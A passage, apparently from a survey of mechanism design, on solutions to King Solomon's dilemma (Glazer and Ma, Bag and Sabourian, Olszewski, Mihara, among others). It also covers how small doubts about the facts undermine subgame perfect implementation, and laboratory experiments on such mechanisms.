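| Ann gives way | Ann 0, Beth 20 | Ann 0, Beth 100 |
| Ann claims, Beth gives way | Ann 100, Beth 0 | Ann 20, Beth 0 |
| Both claim | Ann −5, Beth −40 | Ann −5, Beth 40 |

Beth moves last. If Ann is the owner, contesting her claim would leave Beth with 20 − 60 = −40, so Beth gives way. Ann foresees this and claims the painting. If Beth is the owner, contesting would leave her with 100 − 60 = 40, so she would contest. Ann would then lose 5 by claiming, so she gives way at the start. In both cases the owner gets the painting and nobody pays.

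In Moore and Repullo's mechanism, a challenge leads to a separate test, but here the challenge serves as the test. Beth can contest only by buying the painting for 60, which she would do only if she were the owner.

If Ann is the owner, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which she gives way because Beth plans to contest. Subgame perfection rules it out because Beth would not actually contest if Ann claimed ownership. Pauly writes the rules as a short computer program and verifies them with a formal calculus, but this proves only that some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the right outcome. In this example it is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, because neither woman is ever indifferent between her two answers.

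The fine gives an impostor who moves first a reason not to make a false claim. If Ann is the impostor, she gains 20 when Beth lets her claim stand and loses 5 when Beth contests it, so she concedes only if she thinks Beth is more than 80% likely to contest. A fine of 80 would lower that figure to 20%, but an honest Ann would also lose more if Beth contested by mistake or out of spite.

The judge needs a price between the two values, but he doesn't need to know the values exactly. If he sets the price below both, Beth will contest in either state, so Ann gives up her claim and Beth always gets the painting. If he sets it above both, Beth never contests and Ann always gets it.

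### Letting the claimants set the price

Qin and Yang (2009), in *Make a guess*, note that Glazer and Ma first assumed that the king knew the women's values, and then removed this assumption in an appendix. Their way of doing so was to replace the fixed price with bidding. Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, set out the rules for any number of claimants. With only two, the game runs as follows:

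1. Beth names a fee. If she names zero, Ann gets the prize.
2. Otherwise, Ann claims the prize or gives way. If she claims it, Beth can let the claim stand or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, both women pay the fee. Ann then makes a bid and pays it, and Beth, who has seen Ann's bid, makes her own and pays that. The higher bid wins, and Beth wins a tie.

If Ann is the owner, she can win the contest by bidding 20, because Beth gains nothing by matching that bid. Beth would lose the fee, so she does not challenge. If Beth is the owner, she would match any bid below 100, and Ann will not pay 100 for something worth 20 to her. Both therefore bid nothing, and Beth wins the tie. Beth chose the fee, and she gains by challenging as long as it is below 100. Ann foresees this and concedes.

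The judge no longer needs to know anything about the values, but the women need to know more. With a fixed price of 60, Ann only has to know whether Beth values the painting at more or less than 60. In the bidding game, Ann needs to know Beth's value to choose her bid, and Beth has to predict how Ann will use that knowledge.

Glazer and Ma gave a full proof for two claimants and claimed that the bidding game also worked for three or more, but Bag and Sabourian show that it can then fail. With three or more claimants, everyone except the first names a fee, and the lowest fee applies. Suppose three claimants, in speaking order, value the prize at 20, 50 and 100. If the second and third both name zero, the first gets the prize at once, although she values it least. Neither of the others can prevent this alone by naming a higher fee, because the other's zero would still be the lowest.

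Their other example is harder to repair. Suppose four claimants value the prize at 50, 20, 100 and 100, and the last three all name a fee of 100. The first claims the prize, and nobody finds it worth paying 100 to challenge her. The third claimant could name a lower fee, but the resulting game would have two equilibria, and in one of them the fourth claimant gets the prize. If the third expects that one, she has no reason to lower her fee. The fourth may reason the same way about the third, and then the prize stays with a claimant who values it half as much as either of them.

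In Bag and Sabourian's repair, the claimants name their fees in turn, and the mechanism ignores zeros unless everyone names zero. The winner of a contest must also pay the figure she named. This breaks ties, because when two claimants value the prize equally, the one who named the smaller figure has more to gain from a contest. In every subgame perfect equilibrium, the prize goes to a claimant with the highest value, and nobody pays. If several share the highest value, the prize goes to the last of them in the order. The judge can distribute several identical prizes by repeating the game. The repair still relies on complete information.

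### Claimants who know less about each other

The next group of papers dropped the assumption of complete information. They assume that each claimant knows what the prize is worth to her and whether she values it most, but not what it is worth to her rival. This is plausible for two women who both know which of them is the mother.

These papers also use a different method to predict behaviour. One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well whatever the other claimant does, and better in at least one case. It *strictly dominates* the other if it does better in every case. The method is to delete every dominated strategy, check whether any of the remaining ones have become dominated, and repeat until none are. The mechanism succeeds if every surviving combination of strategies gives the wanted outcome.

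Perry and Reny (1999), in *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, use a second-price auction in which the loser also pays, and they let the winner quit after seeing the result. The rules are simple, but the claimants need four rounds of reasoning about weakly dominated strategies, reasoning that Qin and Yang call "quite involved". Qin and Yang also point out that the mechanism assumes that neither claimant has ruled out the other's true value, and that the impostor believes there is an upper limit to what the prize is worth to the owner.

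*A Simple and General Solution to King Solomon's Problem* (Olszewski, 2003) cut the reasoning to two rounds. The two women simultaneously each say "mine" or "hers". If only one says "mine", she gets the prize. If both say "mine", neither gets anything. If both say "hers", they enter a second-price auction in which each pays a fee but receives from the judge a sum equal to the other's bid. The fee must be smaller than the difference between the two women's values for the prize.

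*The Second-Price Auction Solves King Solomon's Dilemma* (Mihara, 2011) proposes an even simpler design. Each woman decides whether to enter an auction. If only one enters, she gets the prize free. If both enter, each pays a small flat fee and bids in an ordinary second-price auction. The next table gives the payoffs in both designs for values of 100 and 20 and a fee of 5, assuming truthful bids. In the table, "claim" means saying "mine" in Olszewski's design and entering the auction in Mihara's.

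| Who claims | Olszewski: owner, impostor | Mihara: owner, impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Only the impostor | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 75, −5 |
| Neither | 95, 95 | 0, 0 |

In Olszewski's design, the impostor does better not to claim. If neither woman claims, the impostor receives the owner's bid of 100 less the fee, or 95, whereas claiming the prize would give her only 20. The owner claims because she prefers 100 to 95. If one woman claims, the other gets nothing whether or not she claims too.

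In Mihara's design, the owner gains by entering whether or not the impostor does. The impostor can work this out and see that entering would cost her 5 and win her nothing, so she stays out and no auction takes place.

The subsidy leaves Olszewski's design open to bribery. When neither woman claims the prize, the judge pays out 90 more than he collects. Mihara shows that the women could exploit this if the impostor gave the owner 6 to say "hers". The owner would end with 95 + 6 = 101 and the impostor with 95 − 6 = 89, both more than they would get by playing honestly. They could gain even more by inflating their bids, because the judge's payments rise with the bids. Mihara proves that no pair of claimants can profit from a bribe in the flat-fee design, as long as their values are positive and the judge does not accept bids below zero.

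A weakness of Mihara's design is that everyone, including the judge, must know some minimum difference between the two values. If the prize is worth 100 to the owner and 97 to the impostor, a fee of 5 would leave the owner with 100 − 97 − 5 = −2 from a contested auction, so she might stay out. With no fee, the impostor would lose nothing by entering, and the owner would have to pay for her own property. The result also depends on both women discarding their weakly dominated strategies in the same round. If only the owner did so at first, the impostor could still bid more than the prize is worth to her, and the owner could not be sure she would gain by entering.

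Qin and Yang avoid the need for a known difference by letting the fee adjust itself. If both women claim the prize, each makes a bid and also guesses the other's bid, and her fee is

fee = δ × |her guess − the other's bid|

where δ is a fraction that the judge chooses. Her own bid does not affect her fee, so bidding truthfully is still her best policy. Let δ be one half. The owner knows that her rival's value is below 100, so even if she carelessly guesses 100 she pays a fee of 40, and she gains 80 in the auction. The impostor cannot win, and she pays half of whatever error she makes. As long as she is unsure what the prize is worth to the owner, she expects to lose by claiming it.

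An impostor who knew the owner's exact value could guess 100 and avoid the fee. Qin and Yang therefore make one woman, chosen at random, subject to a modified fee. She pays for missing the other woman's bid, as before, and also for guessing higher than the other woman's guess about her. The owner always guesses that the impostor will bid less than 100. If the impostor is chosen, she pays whatever she guesses, because 100 exceeds the owner's guess and any other number misses the owner's bid. This version needs no subsidy and no known minimum difference, but it requires the women to form beliefs about each other's bids and maximise their expected payoffs. Mihara points out that bidders in an ordinary second-price auction don't have to do this.

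The designs compare as follows.

| Design | What a claimant must know about her rival | What else it needs | How it predicts behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Ma, fixed price | Whether the rival's value is above the price | A judge who knows a price between the two values | Subgame perfect equilibrium |
| Glazer and Ma, bidding | Her exact value | Only two claimants, to be sure of the result | Subgame perfect equilibrium |
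| Bag and Sabourian, repaired bidding | Her exact value | Claimants who move in a fixed order | Subgame perfect equilibrium |
| Perry and Reny | Which of them values the prize more | An impostor who puts some limit on the owner's value | Four rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies |
| Olszewski | Which of them values the prize more | A subsidy, and a known minimum difference or a random price | Two rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies |
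| Qin and Yang | Which of them values the prize more | Claimants who maximise expected payoff | One round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, then up to four for strictly dominated ones |
| Mihara | Which of them values the prize more | A known minimum difference | One round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, then up to two for strictly dominated ones |

In the first three designs, the claimants move one at a time, so they can reason backwards from the last move. Bag and Sabourian think this makes their prediction especially attractive. Their repaired game also allows two claimants to value the prize equally, whereas the last four designs require one claimant to value it more than anyone else does. For a dispute between two people, Mihara's design seems the most practical if the judge is confident that their values differ by more than a small fee. Even if both claimants enter by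 mistake, the worst outcome is an ordinary auction with a small charge.

### Willingness to pay and the truth

All these mechanisms identify who values the prize most. In the game with a price of 60, Beth's answer depends on whether the painting is worth more than 60 to her. The judge can infer from her answer who owns the painting only if the owner always values it more than the other claimant does. Glazer and Rubinstein state this condition when they describe Glazer and Ma's solution.

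The condition can easily fail. Suppose that Ann inherited a painting and values it at 100, while Beth is a rich collector who has no right to it but would pay up to 150. The judge knows both figures, assumes that the higher one belongs to the owner, and sets the price of contesting at 120. Beth would gain 30 by contesting, so Ann gives up her claim and Beth gets the painting for nothing. This is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. The mechanism fully implements the goal of giving the painting to whoever values it most, but the judge wanted to give it to its rightful owner.

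The usual reply is to define the problem so that the objection cannot arise. Perry and Reny describe the dilemma as awarding an object to the agent who values it most, and Qin and Yang call that person "the most deserving agent". Bag and Sabourian offer some cases where this is reasonable. A funding body may want to give research grants to the most productive applicants, or a committee may have to divide development grants among local councils that know how much each would benefit. Even in these cases, the judge has to assume that willingness to pay rises with merit. A mediocre laboratory that would close without the grant may value it more than a strong one with other funding.

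In a dispute about a past event, such as who bore a child, this reply answers a different question. It also leaves out other motives for claiming. Guha (2017), in *Testing for Malice*, observes that economists working on Solomon's problem have treated it as a contest between a high-valuation and a low-valuation claimant and have not discussed spite.

Budgets cause a further difficulty because, although nobody pays in equilibrium, the owner's threat to contest is credible only if she is able to pay. Suppose Beth owns the painting and values it at 100 but has only 40 to spend. She cannot pay the price of 60, so Ann can safely claim it. A price of 30 would still deter an impostor who values the painting at 20, and Beth could afford it. If Beth had less than 20, no price would do both. Bag and Sabourian, Qin and Yang, and Mihara do not answer this objection. They all calculate a claimant's payoff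 as the value of the prize minus what she pays, and put no limit on what she can pay.

Glazer and Ma's successors reduced what claimants must know about each other's values, but kept the assumption that the rightful claimant has the highest value. A judge can sometimes make that assumption true, for example by arranging a later audit that will identify and punish anyone who took a licence without being entitled to it. The licence is then worth less to an impostor, however rich she is. Gans and Holden later designed a mechanism that does not depend on who would pay more.

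Glazer and Rubinstein rely on an asymmetry between the claims instead of a difference in preferences. In their opening example, two invigilators see a student receive a whispered message during an exam. One dislikes the student and says the message was "α = 3", the answer to a question. The other likes the student and says it was advice to solve the equation α + 1 = 4 first. Neither has seen the exam. If the message was the advice, the hostile invigilator could have solved the equation and reported the answer. If the message was the answer, the friendly one could hardly have guessed which equation it came from. Glazer and Rubinstein would therefore believe the friendly one.

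Glazer and Rubinstein then show how a judge could create such asymmetries deliberately, by choosing how to describe the conditions for winning to each party. This works only if the judge knows how a cheater would search for a lie and the parties don't think strategically about how he will compare their statements. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a party who understood the judge's method could look for a lie that made the honest party appear to be the cheater, a weakness that Solomon's own test shared.

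## How a small doubt about the facts undoes the result, 2003–2012

All the mechanisms so far assume that the claimants are certain of some fact, such as an item's quality or which of them values a prize more. This assumption is at best nearly true, because real claimants can misremember an event or misjudge an item's quality. Between 2003 and 2012, economists proved that mechanisms that work with perfect information often work much less well with nearly perfect information.

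They did this by studying *information perturbations*, in which each claimant sees a signal of the state instead of the state itself, and the signal is very rarely wrong. The outcomes, the rules and the claimants' preferences in each state stay the same.

### Doubt and dominated strategies

A judge can get around Maskin's condition by having the claimants move in turn. The judge can also have them report simultaneously and assume that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. A Nash equilibrium in which nobody does is called an *undominated Nash equilibrium*. Palfrey and Srivastava showed in 1991 that a judge who can rely on the claimants to play such an equilibrium can fully implement almost any rule.

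Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, asked whether this result survives a small doubt. In their example, the judge wants outcome a in state 1 and outcome c in state 2. Claimant 1 always ranks the outcomes c, a, b. Claimant 2 ranks them a, b, c in state 1 and a, c, b in state 2. The mechanism is:

| | Claimant 2: Left | Claimant 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant 1: Top | a | a |
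| Claimant 1: Bottom | b | c |

In state 1, the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives a. In state 2, Top and Left is still a Nash equilibrium, although a is now the wrong outcome. But Left is weakly dominated for claimant 2 in state 2, because Right does equally well against Top and better against Bottom. Once Left is removed, the only equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives c.

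Suppose the state is 2, but claimant 2 thinks there is one chance in a million that it is 1. Claimant 1 might play Top in state 2 and Bottom in state 1. Left is better than Right against that strategy, because both give claimant 2 the same payoff in state 2, but Left gives him b instead of c in state 1. So Left is no longer dominated, however small the doubt, and the wrong equilibrium returns.

Chung and Ely proved that the same thing happens to every mechanism for a non-monotonic rule, as long as claimants have strict preferences over whatever affects them. They apply this to an employer and an employee who can both observe how profitable the employee's work will be, but a court cannot. If the employer suspects that the employee knows slightly more about the profitability than she does, the two may be unable to implement a contract that ties pay to it.

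The doubt has to concern a claimant's own preferences. If claimant 2 were certain that he preferred c to b, Left would stay dominated whatever else he was unsure about.

### A seller who believes the buyer

Aghion and colleagues extended this work to mechanisms with several stages, starting with the sale described earlier. The buyer announces the quality and pays 14 for "high" or 10 for "low", and the seller can challenge an announcement of "low". A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and then accepts or refuses an offer to buy at 6.

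In the perturbed version, the buyer and the seller each receive a high or a low signal. Let α be the probability that quality is low and ε a small number that measures the doubt. With α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, 40,000 sales would on average divide as follows:

| Quality | Both signals high | Buyer's high, seller's low | Buyer's low, seller's high | Both signals low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,798 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
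| Low | 1 | 1 | 200 | 19,798 |

The seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 sales and the buyer's only once in 10,000.

Suppose the buyer always reports his signal honestly, and the seller knows this. She gets a high signal, so she is 99% sure that quality is high. Then the buyer announces "low". Since she takes him to be honest, she concludes that his signal was low, and she has to decide which signal to believe:

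P(high | buyer's signal low, seller's signal high) = ((1 − α)ε²/2) / ((1 − α)ε²/2 + αε) = 1/201

This is about 0.5%. She now thinks that her own signal was wrong and that the buyer would refuse the offer if she challenged him. A refusal would cost her 9, whereas she gets 10 by letting the announcement stand, so she does not challenge. A buyer with a high signal can therefore announce "low" and pay 10 for an item worth 14 to him, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

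Better information doesn't help. If ε falls to 0.001, the seller starts out 99.9% sure that quality is high, but the buyer's announcement reduces this to 0.05%. The buyer's error rate falls faster than hers, so she has even more reason to defer to him.

The argument depends on the buyer being better informed. A seller with the more accurate signal would trust it over the buyer's report and challenge him. But the buyer is reporting what the item is worth to him, and he will often know this better than the seller.

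Aghion and colleagues also rule out equilibria in which both sides are almost always truthful. If the seller nearly always challenged when her signal was high, a buyer with a high signal would expect to lose about 1 by lying, so he would never lie. The seller would then know that a buyer who announced "low" had a low signal, and she would stop challenging.

### An equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low"

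Errors do more damage when both signals are almost always right but the low one is probably correct if they disagree. In Aghion and colleagues' version, again with α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, there is only a 0.7% chance that quality is high when the buyer's signal is high and the seller's is low.

In one equilibrium, the buyer then announces "low" whatever his signal, the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the offer if she did. A buyer with a high signal does not expect a challenge, so if one comes, he may take it for a mistake by a seller with a low signal. He would then conclude that quality is probably low and refuse the offer. The seller foresees this and accepts 10, so the buyer gets every high-quality item for 4 less than it is worth to him.

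Once there is a small doubt about quality, a challenge can change the buyer's mind about the item, so his threat to refuse can be credible, which it was not when quality was common knowledge.

Aghion and colleagues use *sequential equilibrium*, which extends subgame perfect equilibrium to players with private information. It specifies what each player does and believes at every point in the game. After an unexpected move, a player may hold only beliefs that could arise if everyone occasionally made mistakes. The buyer's belief meets this requirement if sellers with low signals are much more likely than other sellers to challenge by mistake.

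Aghion and colleagues show that their equilibrium passes forward induction, a test in game theory that excludes beliefs that attribute a move to someone who could only lose by it. It passes because a seller with either signal would gain by challenging if the buyer then accepted. The buyer's belief may still seem far-fetched, since a seller with a high signal has a better reason to challenge. The test shows that the belief is permissible, but not that real buyers would hold it.

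### The two theorems

Aghion and colleagues proved that, whatever rule Moore and Repullo's mechanism with money implements under complete information, there are arbitrarily small perturbations under which no equilibrium comes close to both claimants telling the truth throughout. This holds even for monotonic rules, but the theorem uses a strict standard of truthfulness. A claimant who agrees with a report that contradicts her own signal counts as untruthful, even if she is right to defer to someone better informed.

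Their theorem on bad equilibria covers every mechanism with a finite number of stages, whether the claimants move in turn or at the same time. If the mechanism fully implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small perturbation gives it a sequential equilibrium whose outcome is wrong and stays wrong as the perturbation shrinks to zero.

The proof builds on Maskin's:

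1. Because the rule is not monotonic, the strategies that produce the wanted outcome in some state θ are also a Nash equilibrium in another state θ′, where that outcome is wrong.
2. Under complete information, subgame perfection rules them out in θ′, because they include a planned reply that some claimant would not want to carry out there.
3. With a suitable perturbation, an unexpected move can persuade that claimant that the state is θ after all, and in θ the planned reply is the best one.

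Adding more stages can't solve this problem. Moore and Repullo's mechanism, built to escape Maskin's monotonicity condition, works only if the claimants have no doubt at all or the judge can rule out the harmful kinds of doubt. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, concludes that monotonicity is again the central condition.

Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, an early version of the theorem, use an older result by Kreps and Wilson to explain why a tiny change in information can make such a difference. Sequential equilibria do not suddenly multiply when probabilities change slightly, provided that every combination of state and signals was possible to begin with. Common knowledge violates this condition because it makes conflicting signals impossible. Once such signals are possible, even if rare, claimants can use them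 to explain surprising moves.

The theorem also suggests what might be missing from the model that Hart and Moore had doubted. Aghion and colleagues defend the idea that ownership matters when contracts fail. Suppose a seller can invest to make high quality more likely, but only the buyer will see the result. If she owns an item worth 10 elsewhere, she can demand just under 14 and keep the item if the buyer refuses. She then gains nearly 4 from high quality, so she invests almost the efficient amount. Without that fallback, an unsold item is wasted, so an efficient contract must nearly always lead to a sale. But a buyer who is almost sure to get the item will claim its quality is low if this saves him money. The price therefore can't depend much on quality, and the seller has little reason to invest.

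### Why near-certainty is not enough

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone thinks its probability is at least p, everyone thinks the probability that everyone thinks this is at least p, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

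Two people can both be certain of a fact that is far from being common p-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives essentially this example. Someone draws a number from 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each number is slightly less likely than the one before. The fact is true unless the number is 0, which has a probability of 0.1%. Ann learns only which of the groups {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number. Beth learns only which of the groups {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and so on contains it.

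Suppose the number is 4. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, and Beth knows it is 4 or 5, so both are certain the fact is true. But Ann thinks 3 is slightly more likely than 4. If it were 3, Beth would think 2 more likely than 3. If it were 2, Ann would think 1 more likely than 2. If it were 1, Beth would think 0 more likely than 1, and so would think the fact was probably false. A similar chain leads back to 0 from any other number. The fact is therefore never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, although it is true 99.9% of the time.

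A mechanism that requires each claimant to predict the other's predictions could clearly go wrong here. Truth-telling fails even in the sale, where the claimants are much closer to common knowledge. When both signals are high, it is common p-belief that quality is high, with p at almost 99%.

Common p-belief describes what the claimants think before anyone moves, but the seller decides whether to challenge after hearing "low". When her signal is high, an honest buyer would say "low" only about 1% of the time. Being 99% sure beforehand doesn't determine what she will believe in that 1% of cases. The mechanism depends on those cases, because the threat of a challenge keeps the buyer honest.

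Kunimoto (2010), in *How robust is undominated Nash implementation?*, found that the rare cases also determine the result for the mechanisms that Chung and Ely studied. Almost any rule can still be implemented if the judge is certain that the claimants have approximate common knowledge, but only monotonic rules can if the judge is only nearly certain.

### Claimants who know their own minds

Aghion and colleagues allow fewer kinds of perturbation than some earlier work on games, which included rare players with arbitrary tastes, such as a preference for telling the truth. But they allow claimants to be unsure of their own preferences. The equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" depends on this uncertainty, because it requires a challenge to change his belief about what the item is worth to him.

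Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, argue that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. They therefore assume that each claimant is certain of her own preferences and almost certain of the other's. Then a mechanism in which each claimant moves once still works whenever both have correct signals. The second claimant acts as she would under complete information, because the first claimant's move can't change what she believes about her own preferences. The first can therefore predict her reply with very little risk of error.

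Glazer and Ma's game with a fixed price of 60 has this form. Beth contests Ann's claim only if the painting is worth more than 60 to her, so the game can still work if Ann is slightly unsure of Beth's value. It would be less secure if Beth were unsure whether the painting was hers and that doubt affected how much she valued it.

Eccles and Wegner show that Moore and Repullo's three-move mechanism can fail even when claimants know their own preferences. Their example is a contract between a firm and a worker, but the same problem arises in the sale if the fine is 10 instead of 9. Suppose the buyer knows the quality and the seller is almost certain of it. In one equilibrium, he always announces "high" because she would take "low" for a lie and challenge it. When quality is low, he pays 14 for an item worth 10 and ends at −4. If he told the truth, she would challenge him, he would refuse the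 offer, and he would end at 5 − 10 = −5. Because he never says "low", she never learns that she is wrong to treat it as a lie. Under complete information the judge could safely make the fine as large as he liked, but here a larger fine makes the buyer more afraid to report low quality truthfully.

### What survives

Monotonic rules withstand small doubts much better. A judge can often implement them with a mechanism in which both claimants report at once and each would be strictly worse off by departing from the truth. A small enough doubt cannot turn that definite loss into a gain, so the truthful equilibrium survives. Aghion and colleagues show that the other equilibria also stay close to the wanted outcome. Their result holds for any monotonic social choice function when money enters everyone's payoff in the same simple way as in the sale.

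The goal in the sale is not monotonic, but a goal very close to it is. Suppose the item changes hands with a probability of 99% instead of 100%, at the same prices. The buyer would then pay 0.11 for the missing 1% only if quality were high, because that 1% is worth 0.14 to him then and 0.10 otherwise. This is the preference reversal that Maskin's condition requires. But Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the judge must occasionally leave the item unsold when both sides would gain from a sale. Both sides would then have a strong reason to renegotiate.

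In *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, Takahashi and Tercieux (2020) show that the right outcome of the sale remains an equilibrium outcome under every sufficiently small perturbation, though it may be one of several and the claimants' behaviour may change. The same is true of almost any mechanism in which claimants move one at a time and see every move.

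The 40,000 sales in the table show how this can happen. If the seller's payoff is counted only in money, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with a high signal lies about 4% of the time. A seller with a high signal who hears "low" therefore cannot assume that he is honest, and she challenges about 81% of the time. At these rates, the buyer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the seller is indifferent between challenging and keeping quiet. The buyer pays the right price for about 96% of high-quality items, and this share approaches 100% as the signals improve. But the seller's challenge rate stays near 80%, so her behaviour never approaches what it would be under complete information.

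This is partial implementation, and Takahashi and Tercieux accept that full implementation still fails. They also leave open whether the right outcome survives when the number of possible signals is unlimited, as in Morris's example. If the low signal is usually correct when the signals disagree, the sale has both a good equilibrium and a bad one in which the buyer always says "low". The bad equilibrium benefits the buyer at the seller's expense, and the theory does not predict which one they will play.

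## What people do when they play these mechanisms, 2002–2021

Experiments can show whether people reach an equilibrium, and which one. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the disputed fact, can reveal it to both players with certainty or leave a little doubt, and pays them according to the mechanism's rules. In such experiments, many people lied even when the truth would have earned them more.

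### Too few steps of reasoning

Some mechanisms require a long chain of reasoning. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, tested two of these on 174 business students at Penn State University. Both mechanisms start from a game in which two players each choose a or b. Each player earns 100 points if both choose a, 200 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. The judge wants both to choose a, so the mechanism splits the game into ten parts, each worth a tenth of the points, and adds a 50-point fine.

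In Abreu and Matsushima's version, the players submit all ten choices at once, and whoever chooses b earliest pays the fine. If they tie, both pay. Starting with b is always a mistake, because a player who switches to a loses at most 20 points, and whenever the switch loses any points it also avoids the fine. Once both players see this, the same argument applies to the second choice, and so on up to the tenth. In Glazer and Perry's version, the players take turns and see each other's choices, and the last one to choose b pays, so the argument starts at the final move and works backwards.

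The students played 14 rounds for money and earned about $17 on average for less than an hour. Only 15% of the simultaneous games and 10% of the sequential ones ended with *a* throughout. Yet 95% of players in the simultaneous games, and 98% of second movers in the sequential ones, avoided the choice that is a mistake whatever the other player does. They took the first few steps of the argument and then stopped, and taking turns did not make the reasoning easier. With practice, the success rates rose to 30% in the simultaneous games and 18% in the sequential ones by the last round.

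This was a hard test, because both players preferred the outcome that the judge was trying to prevent. Sefton and Yavaş, who ran a similar experiment in 1996, called it an "extremely special implementation problem" for that reason. If both players chose b throughout the simultaneous version and paid the fine, each would earn 150 points instead of 100. This shared interest may therefore explain some of the failure, and two women claiming the same child would not have it.

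When claimants must solve a mechanism by reasoning backwards from its last move, those who stop too soon get the opening report wrong. Shorter mechanisms should therefore do better. An experiment on Solomon's dilemma in *Neither I nor you shall have him* (Elbittar and Di Giannatale, 2017) is consistent with this. It compared Perry and Reny's auction, which takes four rounds of reasoning, with a mechanism by Moore, which wasted less under complete information. The two mechanisms also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning length.

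Experience may not make up for limited foresight. In *Splitting the baby in two*, Ponti (2000) modelled claimants who gradually shift towards strategies that have given them higher payoffs. None of the mechanisms economists had proposed for Solomon's dilemma reliably led such claimants to the right outcome, so he offered an alternative.

In Glazer and Ma's game with a fixed price, players may never learn that their expectations are wrong. Suppose that Ann owns the painting but gives way because she expects Beth to contest her claim. Beth never has to contest, so she never discovers that it would cost her 40, and Ann never discovers that Beth would have backed down. In *Solomon's Dilemma*, Ponti, Gantner and colleagues (2003) ran a laboratory comparison of two mechanisms, one of which fails when claimants learn only from what happens in play. They were concerned that a first mover might choose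 badly if she feared an irrational reply, and a later experiment on a different mechanism found this fear.

### Fear that the other side will make a mistake

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues reported that experiment in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018). Two of them were among the economists behind the fragility theorem. They chose a mechanism that needs only two steps of backward induction, because people manage so few steps of reasoning. The main experiment had 348 students at the University of Melbourne, who earned an average of about A$51 for an hour and a half.

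A seller has an item worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer announces a value and pays half of it unless the seller challenges him. If challenged, he pays a fine of 25 and may buy the item for slightly more than he announced (25 if he said "20", 75 if he said "70"). If he accepts, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the item. In the sale described earlier, the game ended if the buyer announced "high", but here the seller can challenge either announcement.

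When the item is worth 70, the main endings are:

| Ending | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "70", no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| Buyer says "70", challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Buyer says "20", no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Buyer says "20", challenge, buyer accepts | 20 | 50 |
| Buyer says "20", challenge, buyer refuses | −25 | −25 |

When both players knew the value for certain, the last two moves went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93% of lies and fewer than 5% of true reports. Buyers accepted more than 90% of the offers that followed a lie and refused nearly all that followed the truth. The opening reports did not match the theory. Buyers with an item worth 70 said "20" in 31% of cases, and still did so about 25% of the time in the last few rounds.

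To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran a longer version with 90 people and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, buyers thought that a true report of 70 had a 30% chance of provoking a challenge, when the real figure was 9%. They put the chance of a challenge to a lie at 59%, when it was really 85%. A buyer with these average beliefs would expect to earn

- 35 − 60 × 0.304 = 16.8 from the truth
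- 60 − 40 × 0.587 = 36.5 from a lie

At the actual challenge rates, the buyer would have earned 29.5 by telling the truth and 26.0 by lying. But a buyer who thinks a true report has more than a 25% chance of being challenged does better to lie, even if he is certain that the seller will challenge the lie.

The fear can also be self-perpetuating, because a buyer who always lies never sees how sellers respond to the truth. About 27% of the buyers lied in at least nine rounds out of ten, and they told 64% of all the lies.

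Aghion and colleagues then removed the seller's right to challenge a report of 70. The lying rate fell to 7% among buyers who played this version in the second half of a session and knew the value for certain. This is good evidence that the fear caused most of the lies. But the remedy works only in simple cases, such as when the judge needs to learn just one party's preferences. If both parties must report truthfully, each needs some way to challenge the other.

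A small fine would also reduce the fear. With the fine of 5 in the fixed-price game, an honest Ann should claim the painting unless she thinks Beth is more than 95% likely to contest.

### Doubt about the facts

In the same experiment, each student also played ten rounds in which the buyer and the seller each received a signal that was correct 95% of the time in some sessions and 90% in others. In the next table, it counts as a lie when a buyer who received a high signal reports a low one, and as a false challenge when a seller who received a low signal challenges a low report.

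| Accuracy of signals | Buyers with a high signal who lied | High-signal sellers who challenged a low report | Low-signal sellers who made a false challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 90% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

In further sessions, raising the signals' accuracy from 95% to 99% did not much change how often buyers lied, but it roughly halved false challenges, to 10%.

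Uncertainty about the item's value can change how a buyer responds to the final offer. Suppose a buyer with a low signal truthfully says "20" and the seller challenges him. If he thinks she is honest too, he concludes that her signal was high. The two signals are equally reliable, so he now values the item at (70 + 20)/2 = 45, and the offer at 25 seems worth accepting. Buyers in this position accepted almost 30% of the time, compared with 2% when they knew the value. This gives a seller a reason to challenge reports she believes are true.

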